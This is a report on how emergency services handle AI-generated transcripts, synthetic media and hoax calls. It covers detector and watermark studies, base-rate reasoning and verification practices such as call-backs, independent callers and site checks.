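People have less reason to question a false report when it comes from an emergency agency. A resident might ignore a stranger's hurricane map but would expect the county emergency manager to have checked one. Inside the agency, an AI-generated transcript or damage map can look like a finished record without showing how uncertain it is.

An error spreads as people and software copy it. Suppose transcription software turns "Fifteenth Street" into "Fiftieth Street". The wrong address goes into the call record, then into a summary and onto a map. Automated crime-alert services outside government may also pick it up from the radio. A dispatcher who compares the summary with the map will find that they agree, but only because both come from the same misheard word. Someone who later corrects the transcript may still have to correct the summary, the map and any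 public alert separately.

Some errors are also much easier to discover than others. A rescue team that reaches an intact neighborhood can see that the damage map is wrong. But if the map shows no damage in a neighborhood that has collapsed, nobody may go there, and the mistake can go unnoticed until survivors manage to call for help.

Many centers don't update a call's code after the crew responds, so an error may stay in the record even when the crew discovers it. Guey and colleagues point out that old call records and dispatch decisions are the most obvious material for training new dispatch tools. An uncorrected error could therefore affect calls years later.

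Agencies can limit this by keeping the original recording, message or image attached to whatever the AI produced from it. The Ohio system shows dispatchers the original text, so an interpreter could still find a mistranslation.

### What the tools can do better than people

The best evidence of a gain in speed comes from a randomized trial in Copenhagen, which used an older kind of AI that doesn't generate text. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes software that analyzed emergency calls for signs that someone's heart had stopped. Across 169,049 calls, it detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. When it alerted dispatchers to a real arrest, the alert came about 20 seconds before they recognized it.

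But the alerts didn't significantly improve the dispatchers' performance. They recognized 93.1% of cardiac arrests when they saw the alerts and 90.5% when the alerts were hidden. One likely reason is that about 82% of the alerts were false, so dispatchers had learned not to rely on them.

Those false alarms may still have been worth acting on. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every alert would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest. By the dispatch rule, this is worthwhile if missing a cardiac arrest is more than 28 times as harmful as sending an ambulance needlessly, which is almost certainly true unless the service is short of ambulances. A dispatcher could also respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient is breathing, which takes only a few seconds.

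Generative AI has done well in simulated emergency calls. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used one AI agent as the caller and another as the dispatcher, and four physicians assessed 100 cases. The AI dispatcher contacted the right other agencies in 94% of cases and gave advice in 91%, in language that scored as easy to read. These results make the system promising for training dispatchers, but they are weaker evidence about real calls, where a caller may be crying, mumbling or speaking over a siren.

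There is little evidence about these tools from actual emergency services. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomized trials, and together they showed no consistent improvement in dispatch. Eleven others built models from past records, but none tested its model on independent data, such as calls from another service. A center that buys one of these tools can't assume it will work as well on its own callers as it did in the study.

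## Can an AI-generated report be recognised by inspecting it?

Inspection can sometimes identify an AI-generated report, but not reliably enough for an emergency service to accept or reject reports on that basis. People judging a picture or voice often do only a little better than guessing. Detection software performs poorly on short posts, video from new generators and compressed phone audio. A watermark can be good evidence that a picture came from an AI tool, but many AI-generated pictures have no readable watermark.

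There are three ways to inspect a report. A person can look or listen for mistakes, such as extra fingers or garbled signs. Software called a statistical detector can look for patterns that are more common in AI-made material than in human-made material. Software can also read a mark of origin, which is a signal that an AI tool or a camera adds to a file when creating it. The mark records where the report came from, which people would otherwise have to infer from mistakes or patterns.

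### What people can see and hear

In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people sorted difficult images into real and AI-generated, and were right 54% of the time. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognized 58% of AI images of everyday life but only 40% of those showing special scenarios. They caught more after seeing a few examples.

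AI-generated video is no easier to recognise. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 short silent clips, half of them real, and the viewers judged 60% correctly. They identified 79% of the clips that AI had made by animating a still picture, but only 43% of those made from a written description.

They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. In an emergency, this error can be as dangerous as believing a fake, because someone who dismisses real flood footage may stay in the flood's path. When a flash flood killed at least 1,200 people in Nepal and Tibet in August 2026, some social media users called the whole disaster a hoax, according to Full Fact's *No, the Nepal flash flood was not a hoax*.

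*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that put people's average accuracy at detecting synthetic voices at about 62%, though this estimate rests on only eight results. Professional experience may not prevent mistakes. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two forensic voice examiners, whose usual task is to judge whether two recordings come from the same speaker. Synthetic speech could still pass as the same speaker even when the examiners explicitly considered that it might be synthetic. A parent who recognizes a daughter's voice on the phone makes the same comparison much more quickly.

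Training can help people recognise AI-generated images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 30-minute session in which an expert showed US intelligence analysts patterns in 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. Afterwards, the analysts were better at telling the two apart. But they took part in 2024, and newer image generators make fewer of the mistakes that such a session teaches people to notice.

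### Does asking a chatbot teach people to spot fakes?

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged news headlines with pictures, half of them fabricated. They discussed each item with a chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them to change wrong answers, then judged new items alone.

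Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points during conversations with the chatbot, but the participants gained no lasting skill. On the new items, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy at the start of the sessions, before they used the chatbot, fell by less than half as much, possibly by chance. Some of the drop may therefore come from tiredness or from getting used to help. The study could not test this because everyone used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group.

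The 21-point gain may also be larger than people would get in an emergency. The researchers removed six of their 55 items because the chatbot got them wrong. In a small pilot, the chatbot judged every item correctly with web search but only 43% without it, partly because it declined to answer some. In the first minutes of an emergency, the web may contain nothing about the event except the false report.

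### Detecting AI-written disaster posts

A fifteen-word post gives an inspector very little evidence of whether AI wrote it. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested how well detectors work on such short posts. The study took 3,000 real posts from nine disasters between 2012 and 2017, before modern chatbots existed, and used an AI model to make three more versions of each.

| Version | How it came about | Example, from the 2017 Mexico earthquake |
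|---|---|---|
| Original | A person wrote it | The number of victims "has grown up to 319" |
| Proofread | AI corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation | The number "has grown to 319" |
| AI-written | AI wrote a new post from a list of the original's facts | "At least 319 people were killed by Mexico's earthquake, officials say" |
| AI-written with emotion | AI added a short emotional phrase | The same post, opening with "A worrying development" |

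Working from a list of facts kept the AI from simply copying the person's wording. In this example, it also added "officials say", which makes the claim sound better supported.

The researchers tested OSM-Det, a detector trained on social media posts, and three methods that rely on general language models. One method simply asks a model whether a person or an AI wrote the post. The other two, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, measure how predictable the words are, since AI tends to choose words that a language model considers likely. Binoculars calculates a ratio:

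B = average surprise of the words actually used ÷ average surprise expected from a language model's own choices

A low value of B suggests that AI wrote the text. A few odd words make little difference to the average in a long essay, but they can change the result for a short post. These three methods, used with different language models, gave 14 detectors in addition to OSM-Det.

Given a random AI-written post and a random human-written one, a useful detector would usually rate the AI-written post as more likely to be AI. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. OSM-Det was right 52.1% of the time, and the other 14 detectors were right between 40.2% and 51.7% of the time. Twelve of the 15 were below 50%, so they tended to rate the AI-written posts as more human than the human-written ones.

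An agency would also have to decide how suspicious a post must look before the detector flags it. Zhou and Zhan chose these thresholds using posts from other disasters. "Strict" in the table means they aimed to flag at most 5% of human-written posts.

| Detector and threshold | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det, original threshold | 39.0% | 37.8% |
| OSM-Det, strict | 10.4% | 6.7% |
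| Best of the other 14, strict | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Asking the model Llama, threshold chosen for balance | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| OSM-Det with its last step retrained on disaster posts, strict | 28.1% | 1.7% |

The retrained detector scored much higher, ranking pairs of posts correctly 81.7% of the time, but this was partly because of accidents in how the researchers had built the collection. For example, cleaning had removed usernames that the AI had invented, so 10.8% of the AI posts contained a retweet marker with no username after it, while none of the human posts did. A crude program using only seven surface features, such as hashtags and length, separated original posts from plain AI-written ones better than the retrained detector (78.4% against 73.3%). When the researchers removed these clues and retrained the detector, its score on that comparison fell to 59.4%.

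AI proofreading barely changed how often detectors flagged genuine posts. Among the six detectors with separate figures, the largest increase was from 1.8% of original posts to 2.5% of proofread ones. The AI had left about half the posts unchanged, so the increase among those it corrected was roughly one and a half percentage points. This is mildly reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot to fix their spelling before posting a call for help. But the same detectors hardly flagged any posts, even those written entirely by AI, and the study didn't test heavier rewriting or translation.

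Adding emotion made AI-generated posts harder to detect. One tool's detection rate fell from 3.0% to 1.1%, although the facts and the author were the same.

The study used only one small AI model to write the posts and only freely available detectors to check them. A commercial detector might do better. But the researchers had trained their model to write like people posting about disasters, and a determined hoaxer could do the same.

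### Crisis videos and phone calls

For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events. They gave the first frame of each clip to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. A hoaxer could likewise use a genuine photograph of a fire to generate a video of a building collapsing when it is still standing.

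On earlier test videos, seven specialized detectors rated a fake as more likely to be AI-generated than a real clip between 68% and 99% of the time. On the crisis videos, their average fell to between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. With a threshold that flagged 5% of real clips, they caught an average of 2.8% to 7.5% of the fakes, about as many as flagging 5% of clips at random would catch.

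Human reviewers spotted 69% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 53% of those from commercial ones. Detection software also did poorly on the 633 fakes that fooled all five reviewers, so people can't rely on it to catch what they miss.

Fake videos are even harder to detect after they have been shared. AI models trained specifically to detect fake video caught an average of 46% of the fakes, but only 1.4% after researchers simulated the changes that a video undergoes on social media. A public information officer usually sees a copy that has already been changed in this way.

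Phone compression also makes fake voices harder to detect, because it discards some of the detail in a voice. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured a detector's equal error rate, the rate at which it misses fakes and wrongly flags genuine recordings when its threshold is set to make the two equal. The rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on audio with unfamiliar compression. At the higher rate, an emergency center using this detector would wrongly flag nearly one in four genuine callers.

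This detector was fairly simple, and others are more accurate. But *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that newer, AI-based compression sharply weakens even otherwise robust systems. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that two such methods mainly made detectors worse at recognizing genuine speech at low data rates. If phone services adopt these methods, a detector could wrongly flag a frightened caller with a poor connection as AI-generated.

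### Why most flagged reports could be genuine

Tereszcuk (2026) reports in *Fact Check* that, after the Nepal flood, an online detector rated a video of a destroyed village street 97.2% likely to be AI-generated. The video also had visible glitches, so the verdict was probably right. But even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the reports it flags if few of the reports it checks are fabricated.

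As an illustration, suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are fabricated. Assume that AI wrote all 20 and that people wrote the rest. A detector catches 90% of the fabricated reports and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It flags 18 fabricated reports and 49 genuine ones, or 67 in total. The genuine share of the flagged reports is

(0.05 × 980) ÷ (0.05 × 980 + 0.90 × 20) = 49 ÷ 67 ≈ 73%

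The detector would have to wrongly flag no more than 1.8% of genuine reports for even half of its flags to be correct. The table compares this hypothetical detector with two from CrisisFake, applied to the same 1,000 reports.

| Detector | Fabricated reports flagged | Genuine reports flagged | Genuine share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 73% |
| OSM-Det, retrained and strict | about 6 of 20 | about 17 of 980 | 75% |
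| OSM-Det, original threshold | about 8 of 20 | about 370 of 980 | 98% |

A dispatcher shouldn't ignore a report just because a detector has flagged it. In the invented example, a flagged report still has a 73% chance of being genuine, far above the 1% threshold in the dispatch rule example. Even if half of the 1,000 reports were fabricated, 25 of the 475 flagged reports would be genuine, or about 5%, which is still above the threshold.

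A good detector could still help an information officer decide which posts to check first. With the hypothetical detector, checking 67 reports would uncover 18 of the 20 fabrications. With OSM-Det at its original threshold, the officer would have to check about 378 reports to find eight fabrications, and would find just as many by picking 378 reports at random.

### What a watermark can prove

Marks that identify an image's origin avoid much of this guesswork. OpenAI puts two kinds in the images its tools generate. Content Credentials are signed metadata attached to the file, which can show which tool made or edited the image and when. Software can check the cryptographic signature to confirm who issued the metadata, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the image itself. Software can detect it, often even in a screenshot.

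The day after the Nepal flood, a Facebook user posted two pictures that seemed to show a town before and after the water came through. An Instagram post said the town was Trishuli Bazaar, which the flood had hit. Lead Stories staff uploaded the pictures to OpenAI's public checking tool, first as the combined image from Facebook and then separately (*Fact Check*, 2026). The tool found a SynthID watermark each time, so the watermark had survived posting on Facebook.

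That is strong evidence that an OpenAI tool processed the pictures. It doesn't by itself show that the scene was invented, because the tool adds the same mark to real photographs it edits. In this case, the landscape also didn't match Trishuli Bazaar.

An AI watermark on a picture of a real event can easily mislead people. An AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026) describes a photo of a US pilot in Kuwait that had a SynthID watermark and showed only four fingers on each hand. But a video showed the same scene, so the event appears to have been real, and somebody had apparently used AI to sharpen a genuine photo. An agency that treated the watermark as proof of a hoax would have been wrong about the event.

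*Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster* (Nicholas, 2026) collects other posts about the Nepal flood that show what a check for AI marks can miss.

| What the post claimed to show | What it was | Would an AI mark expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| A town before and after the flood | AI-generated pictures | Yes |
| Bridges collapsing in the flood | AI-generated video | Yes |
| A mudslide in Nepal | Real footage from Japan in 2021 | No |
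| Mud burying a village in Nepal | Real footage from India in 2025 | No |
| A disaster caused by a US research facility | Real footage of the landslide with a false explanation | No |

The post with the Japanese footage had more than 360,000 views, and no AI check would have found anything wrong with it.

### What a missing mark can't prove

If OpenAI's tool finds no mark, the picture may be a photograph, but it may also come from another company's generator, or heavy cropping or compression may have damaged the watermark. People can also run some generators on their own computers, where no company can ensure that a mark is added.

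A missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is genuine. If 20 of 100 flood pictures are AI-generated and 12 of those have a readable mark, removing the 12 leaves 88 pictures, of which eight are AI-generated. This reduces the AI-generated share from 20% to 9%, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that an unmarked picture is genuine.

The software that reads the marks can also fail. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) got conflicting answers from Google's chatbot Gemini, first that a White House image contained Google's AI mark, then that the same image was an authentic photograph. Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini gave confused results within a single chat. Google said in July that it had fixed this fault.

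Watermarks are least useful for the short texts that people send in emergencies. OpenAI's text watermark uses a secret key to bias the model's random choice of each next word. No single choice reveals the watermark, but over a long passage the choices match the key's pattern more often than chance would explain. Before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages in which detection was weaker, its detector caught 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

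Wu and colleagues note that a European Union duty to mark AI-generated content took effect in August 2026. But the accompanying code of practice doesn't require watermarks in texts shorter than about 150 English words, and the AI-written posts in CrisisFake averaged 13 words. OpenAI also limits access to its text detector to research and similar institutions, so a 911 center couldn't routinely use it.

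### "Made by AI" doesn't mean "false"

Even a perfect detector would show only who or what produced a report, not whether the emergency was real. In China, the authorities detained someone who had published a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, although the post was correctly labelled as AI-generated. A hoaxer can also type a false call for help by hand, and both a detector and a watermark check would correctly find no AI.

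Genuine reports can fail the same checks. Someone trapped by a flood may use a chatbot to translate a message or make it clearer. In the Ohio county whose text-to-911 service couldn't read Nepali in Latin letters, a Nepali speaker might reasonably use a chatbot to write to the dispatcher in English. If the center filtered out AI-written messages, it could reject that person's true report.

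## Which verification practices have worked, and do they still work?

The checks that hold up best use evidence the hoaxer doesn't control, such as a school secretary's answer or a camera at the reported scene. Checks that depend on how a caller sounds or what a picture shows are weaker now, because software can fake both convincingly. Nearly all the evidence comes from individual cases, few of which involved synthetic media, so this ranking rests partly on reasoning about how each check works.

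### Asking for detail

A call-taker can ask for details that a witness would know but a distant hoaxer might not, then check the answers against a map, floor plan or staff list.

Checking callers' details against schools' actual staff and rooms exposed several hoaxes during a wave of false school shooting reports in the United States in early 2023. In Hastings, Nebraska, the caller claimed to be a teacher in a particular room. The 911 center was immediately suspicious because neither the teacher nor the room existed, according to NPR's *What could make a hoax call reporting a school shooting worse?* In Jefferson, Ohio, a man calling himself Michael Clark said a student had shot two others in "Math Room 35", which didn't match the school's layout. A caller to Burley, Idaho, also invented a classroom and a teacher, as McLaughlin reports in *Some use the hoax known as 'swatting' to spread misinformation*.

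None of these accounts includes how long the check took. A call-taker with the staff list on screen could probably do it in seconds, but one without the list would have to phone the school.

The hoaxers in 2023 failed because they hadn't done enough research, and AI makes that research easier. Many schools publish their teachers' names, and a chatbot could find one during the call. The Public Safety Threat Alliance says swatters already collect staff lists and home layouts. It advises call-takers to press for very fine physical details, which are less likely to be online. For example, a call-taker might ask what the caller can see from the window.

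Such questions can also make a genuine caller seem to be lying. A substitute teacher hiding in an unfamiliar building may not know the room number, and a frightened student may get it wrong. A wrong answer is therefore a better reason to check further than to dismiss the call.

### Calling back

Whether calling back helps verify a report depends on which number the call-taker dials. If the hoaxer used a throwaway internet number, dialing it reaches the hoaxer, who can repeat the story. The Public Safety Threat Alliance considers call-backs to internet calling numbers useless for verification, and 466 respondents to its survey named internet calling services as a challenge.

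A call-back can help when a hoaxer has faked someone else's number. The FBI's *Threat Actors Use "Swatting" to Target Victims Nationwide* (2025) warns that swatters can make a false report appear to come from the victim. Calling the displayed number may reach its real owner, who can say that nothing is wrong. But if nobody answers, the call-taker learns very little.

The most reliable form of callback uses a number the agency already has on file. Reddish (2025), in *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response*, imagines a cloned voice of a station officer phoning a firehouse and sending the crew across town for training, so that they are away when a real fire breaks out nearby. He recommends that crews call back to confirm any unusual order. This takes a minute or so, and it works however good the imitation is, because the crew speaks to the real officer.

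CISA suggests that people who are likely targets of swatting give the 911 center their contact details and agree on a code word, which the center stores in its dispatch system and changes regularly. A caller using a cloned voice wouldn't know the word. But only people who expect to become targets will register, and someone in real danger may forget the word.

### The FBI's signs of a swatting call

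In August 2026, the FBI published an updated list of signs that a call may be a hoax. Some concern the caller's words and voice, and others the circumstances of the call. The signs in the table below are the FBI's, but the last column is inference.

| Sign | Where it appears | How a hoaxer could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The caller is oddly calm or seems to be reading a script | Voice | Generate a panicked voice |
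| The caller mispronounces local names | Voice | Correct the pronunciation before calling |
| Details are vague, or answers change | Words | Use AI to research the place and keep the story consistent |
| Nobody else has reported the incident | Outside the call | Make more calls in different voices |
| The call comes in on a non-emergency line or to a public place | Outside the call | Find a service that can reach 911 |
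| The number belongs to an internet calling service, or appears as all zeros, all nines or blocked | Outside the call | Display a local number |
| The call comes from abroad | Outside the call | Disguise its origin |

Synthetic speech can easily remove the first two signs, and it helps remove the third if the software also writes the answers. It doesn't change which line the call arrives on. A hoaxer can also get around the signs outside the call, but that takes extra work of a different kind.

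Listening for signs in a caller's voice has never been a very reliable way to detect hoaxes. Diaz (2026), in *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, reports that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects. Asking about missing background noise helps less when a hoaxer can play a recording of gunfire and screaming. The Public Safety Threat Alliance's survey counted 262 reports of AI-generated voices, which call-takers noticed by their robotic tone, flat delivery or unusual phrasing. The count therefore omits synthetic voices that sounded human, and it may include human callers who sounded odd.

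A call made with a synthetic voice can still contain other signs that the report is false. In March 2026, a caller with an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 from a police dispatch center and threatened to set off a bomb. The caller refused to give any personal information, which is suspicious whether or not the voice sounds real.

The FBI says to consider the signs "in context and not individually". This is sensible because each sign can have an innocent explanation. Many people use internet phone services, and someone who collapses at home may have only one witness. Several signs together are stronger evidence, but they may share a cause. The FBI notes that a swatter may call a non-emergency line because the internet service can't dial 911, so a call-taker who treats the number and the line as separate signs is counting much the same fact twice.

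The FBI's list of warning signs is for the public, including school and hospital staff who may receive hoax calls. The FBI doesn't say how often each sign appears in hoaxes or in genuine calls, so a call-taker can't use the list to calculate how likely a report is to be false.

### Counting independent callers

A single call about a shooting in a crowded school is suspicious because a real shooting would normally prompt many calls. Checking for other calls takes a few seconds if they appear on the same screen. A lone call is more suspicious for some kinds of emergency than for others. OPCD, the agency that runs New Orleans's 911 center, reports in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* that most car crashes in the city bring a large number of 911 calls. A lone report of a crash on a busy road is therefore more suspicious than a lone report of a heart attack in an apartment.

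The number of calls matters less than whether they are independent. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a report of a warehouse fire has a 10% chance of being true. Suppose also that each independent source is five times as likely to appear if the fire is real as if it isn't. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each source multiplies them by 5. After n independent sources, the probability is

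5ⁿ / (5ⁿ + 9)

| Evidence | Probability that the fire is real |
|---|---|
| No further source | 10% |
| One source | 36% |
| Two independent sources | 74% |
| Three independent sources | 93% |
| Three copies of one image | 36% |

Second and third copies of an image add no evidence of a fire, since anyone can copy an image whether or not there is a fire. Several AI-generated views of one invented fire should also count as one source, even if they look like different people's photographs.

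AI can also make each independent picture weaker evidence. If fakes become so common that a picture is only twice as likely to appear when the fire is real as when it isn't, three independent pictures raise the probability of a real fire to 47% instead of 93%.

Callers can also make the same mistake without copying each other. On July 22, 2016, a gunman killed nine people around a shopping mall in Munich. The Local reports that witnesses saw two plainclothes police officers draw their weapons and run towards him, and told police there were three armed men. These witnesses described what they had seen themselves, and more calls from the same spot would have made the false report of three gunmen look more certain.

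Munich police received about 4,300 emergency calls between 6 pm and midnight. There were 71 reports of gunshots, according to LINKS Community Center's *Terror-Attack in Munich*. Callers described shootings in several parts of the city, but there had been only one, around the mall. TIME reports that police decided to share unverified information from callers and other sources with the public. Their chief spokesman, Marcus da Gloria Martins, conceded that this may have helped spread panic but said police had a duty to keep people safe.

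In London the following year, many people reported shots when there had been none. On November 24, 2017, a scuffle on an underground platform at Oxford Circus caused passengers to flee. The Metropolitan Police received "numerous" emergency calls about shots in several places, according to Euronews' *Met Police said there was "no evidence of shots fired or casualties"* (2017). Police took around 90 minutes to announce that they had found no evidence of shots, and ambulances took nine people to hospital, The Herald reports. Most callers probably saw other people running and assumed there was a gunman.

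A call-taker can reduce this problem by asking what each caller personally saw or heard, and where they were. Calls from a hundred people who ran because others were running add little evidence of a shooting. But police in Munich could hardly have questioned 12 callers a minute this carefully.

Neither case involved AI. Reddish asks what a 911 center should do if dozens of similar calls report an incident that doesn't exist, and no agency seems to have published a tested answer. If one person can make all those calls in different voices, a lack of other callers is still a warning sign, but multiple calls become weaker evidence that the incident is real.

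### Comparing calls between centers

Several calls about one place may support a report, but nearly identical calls about different places suggest a hoax. NPR (2022) traced a single internet phone number that had called 125 places in 19 states, sometimes with only four seconds between calls. Schools, police, fire departments and dispatch centers made up 92% of those places. A center that received only one of these calls couldn't have seen the pattern.

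Fusion centers, where US agencies share information about threats, can pass on warnings. When historically Black colleges received a series of identical bomb threats in 2022, many knew about the series before their own threat arrived, according to WFAE (2023). Checking a threat against a warning takes the receiving center almost no time if the warning is already on its screen.

Many centers don't get such warnings. In the Public Safety Threat Alliance's survey, 277 respondents said no central authority or outside agency tracked their swatting data. Hoaxers can also use AI to change the wording and voice of every call, which would make the pattern harder to recognize. The timing and the kind of place called might still reveal the hoax.

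### Asking someone at the place

The quickest way to check many reports is to phone someone who can look. The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends that 911 centers arrange contacts in advance with schools and large employers. The call-taker or a colleague then dials the number on file and asks whether there are any signs of an emergency.

Checking on the supposed victim directly worked in the Montana kidnapping hoax because the daughter's colleagues could see her at work, despite the imitation of her voice. In the Boone County case, police found the daughter in person, which would normally take longer than a phone call.

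A school secretary who says everything is quiet may not have heard shots at the other end of the building. In a hostage-taking, a gunman may force the person answering to say that all is well. An unanswered phone is even harder to interpret, because staff may be hiding from a shooter or may have gone home for the evening. Phoning the school is most useful when the person who answers can check the exact room named in the original report and then ring back.

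### Checking cameras and sensors

Cameras and sensors can help check a site when nobody there answers the phone. For the Lancaster bridge, Network Rail checked cameras and sensors while a team went to inspect it, which the minister called a "parallel approach" in his answer on Parallel Parliament.

The closure still lasted about an hour and a half, according to 1News. The inspectors established that the bridge was intact, and the minister didn't say what the cameras showed or how quickly. The case is therefore good evidence for checking the bridge itself, but it does little to show that a camera could have replaced the inspectors' visit.

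A clear camera view can outweigh several pictures from strangers. In the warehouse illustration, two independent sources raised the probability of a fire to 74%, or odds of 25 to 9. Suppose a camera outside the warehouse shows no smoke, and that this is 100 times less likely if the building is on fire than if it isn't. The odds fall to 25 to 900, or a probability of about 3%. That is still above the 1% threshold in the dispatch rule example, so someone should go and look, but the service has less reason to send every engine it has.

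Checking a camera feed only works if the camera covers the right place and is showing live pictures. The FBI's 2025 notice says that swatters may use hacked smart home devices, so a private doorbell camera isn't necessarily trustworthy. Agencies should also open the feed themselves, because AI could have made a clip that a stranger says came from the camera.

### Locating and dating a picture

Investigators check where a picture was taken by comparing its landmarks, signs, vegetation and terrain with maps or known photographs. They check when it was taken by looking for earlier copies, checking the weather and shadows, or asking the photographer for the original file.

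After the Boston Marathon bombing, the Associated Press used the original file to check a photograph that appeared to show a suspect leaving the scene. According to an account quoted in First Draft's *A crash course in verification from the Boston Marathon bombing*, the agency asked David Green, a Florida businessman who had run the race, for a high-resolution version. The file's resolution and time stamp convinced the photo department that the photograph was real.

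A photograph's detail and time stamp would be weaker evidence now, because image generators can produce detailed pictures and anyone with the right software can change a file's time stamp. The agency could still speak to Green to establish whether he had been at the race, and compare his picture with photographs taken by people standing nearby.

Local knowledge can be much faster. During a false report of a shooting at Canyon Ridge High School in Twin Falls, Idaho, in February 2023, people posted videos supposedly from the scene. Josh Palmer, the city's information officer, could tell they were from somewhere else because the landscape wasn't the high desert around Twin Falls. McLaughlin reports that Palmer's team began removing fake videos and links within minutes, but more kept appearing. Even after police told parents the school was safe, some still believed that children had died.

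An image generator can now put the right landscape in the background. The picture of Carlisle Bridge was persuasive because it showed a real bridge. Someone checking it against a map could have confirmed the location, but not whether the bridge was damaged.

Searching for earlier copies works well against old footage with a new caption. *Analyzing the use of fact-checking tools in disaster-risk reduction in Europe* (Komendantova, Zobeidi and Yazdanpanah, 2025) describes TinEye, which searches the web for similar images. A search takes under a minute and could expose a flood picture from 2021 presented as new. But an empty result doesn't help to distinguish a newly generated picture from a genuine photograph that a resident has just taken, because neither has an earlier copy to find.

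### Volunteer verification teams

Remote volunteers can check more posts than an emergency agency's staff can read. After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, people could text a free number, 4636, to ask for help. Volunteers who spoke Haitian Creole, many of them living abroad, translated the messages and worked out where they came from. Other volunteers added reports to a public online map that ran on software from Ushahidi, a technology nonprofit.

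Much of this work made reports usable without proving them true. A volunteer in Boston might recognize a street name in Port-au-Prince and find its coordinates, but couldn't tell whether anyone was trapped there. The same applies to later teams, such as the Portuguese volunteers who located people asking for help after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria.

Using volunteers saves an agency staff time, but it has to recruit and brief them before the disaster. If it waits until the first evening to look for Creole speakers, finding them can take longer than the checking.

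An unorganized crowd can do harm. After the Boston Marathon bombing, users of Reddit and other sites examined photographs of the race and accused people who had nothing to do with the attack. First Draft quotes James Surowiecki's argument in the *New Yorker* that Reddit should have copied a NASA project from 2000 and 2001, in which tens of thousands of amateurs marked craters in pictures of Mars. Their combined judgments were almost as good as those of an experienced geologist.

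The comparison is useful if volunteers judge each picture before they see anyone else's answer. Otherwise, ten volunteers may all repeat the first one's mistake. But craters are visible in the picture, whereas a photograph of a man with a backpack doesn't show whether he is carrying a bomb, so even volunteers who judge it independently can't tell.

Matching an AI-generated picture to a real street doesn't confirm that the event it shows happened. Volunteers who make such a match may make the false report look more credible, because people can easily mistake a location match for confirmation of the event. A team can avoid this by also finding a resident of that street who can look outside and check the report.

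### Sending a first crew to look

In a staged response, a small crew goes first and reports back, and the service uses that report to decide how many more crews to send. This check works the same way whether the caller is lying, mistaken or AI-generated.

Police in Salina, Kansas, used a version of this practice on May 27, 2026. At about 8:20 pm, a caller said that armed people were holding a kidnapped hostage in a home. Police suspected swatting but still went, spoke to the people who lived there, and learned that nothing was wrong, according to Salina Post's *Police* (2026). The report doesn't give the number of officers who went or the time the response took.

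The response in Twin Falls was much larger, with tactical teams, ambulances and helicopters. The call came in at 9:47 am, and police had searched the whole school three times by 10:40. Meanwhile, about 1,200 students hid in classrooms and bathrooms, and some texted their parents that they had heard gunshots. A hoax can therefore lead to sincere but mistaken reports soon after police arrive, so the earliest calls are the most useful for judging whether anyone saw a gunman.

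A smaller first response isn't always safe. If someone is shooting children, the first officers have to go in immediately. Lieutenant Craig Stotts of the Twin Falls police said that their first aim was to "stop the killing". Other crews set off at the same time, because people could die if they waited for the first officers' report. What those officers find determines whether the other crews continue.

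The first crew can also harm someone. WSOC-TV reports that a hoax caller claimed to have a rifle and a pipe bomb and threatened to shoot any police who came. Officers surrounded a man named Rose, who was out jogging, and one drew a gun and ordered him to the ground. They held him for 11 minutes. A staged response reduces the number of armed people at the scene, but the first officers to arrive still need to know how doubtful the report is.

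### How strong is the evidence?

None of these cases is a controlled test. The table gives the best evidence for each practice and lists any cases where the practice was used against actual or suspected synthetic media.

| Practice | Best evidence | Use against synthetic media |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for detail | Field record: the 2023 school hoaxes | Partial: the caller in the March 2026 bomb threat refused to give details |
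| Calling back | Expert advice | None documented here |
| Counting independent callers | Field record, including serious failures in Munich and London | None documented here |
| Comparing calls between centers | Field record: the 2022 college bomb threats | None documented here |
| Asking someone at the place | Field record: the Montana workplace | Yes, against an apparently cloned voice |
| Checking cameras and sensors | Field record: Lancaster, where their contribution is unclear | Yes, against a suspected AI picture |
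| Locating and dating a picture | Field record: Boston and Twin Falls | Yes, when the landscape in pictures of the Nepal flood didn't match the town |
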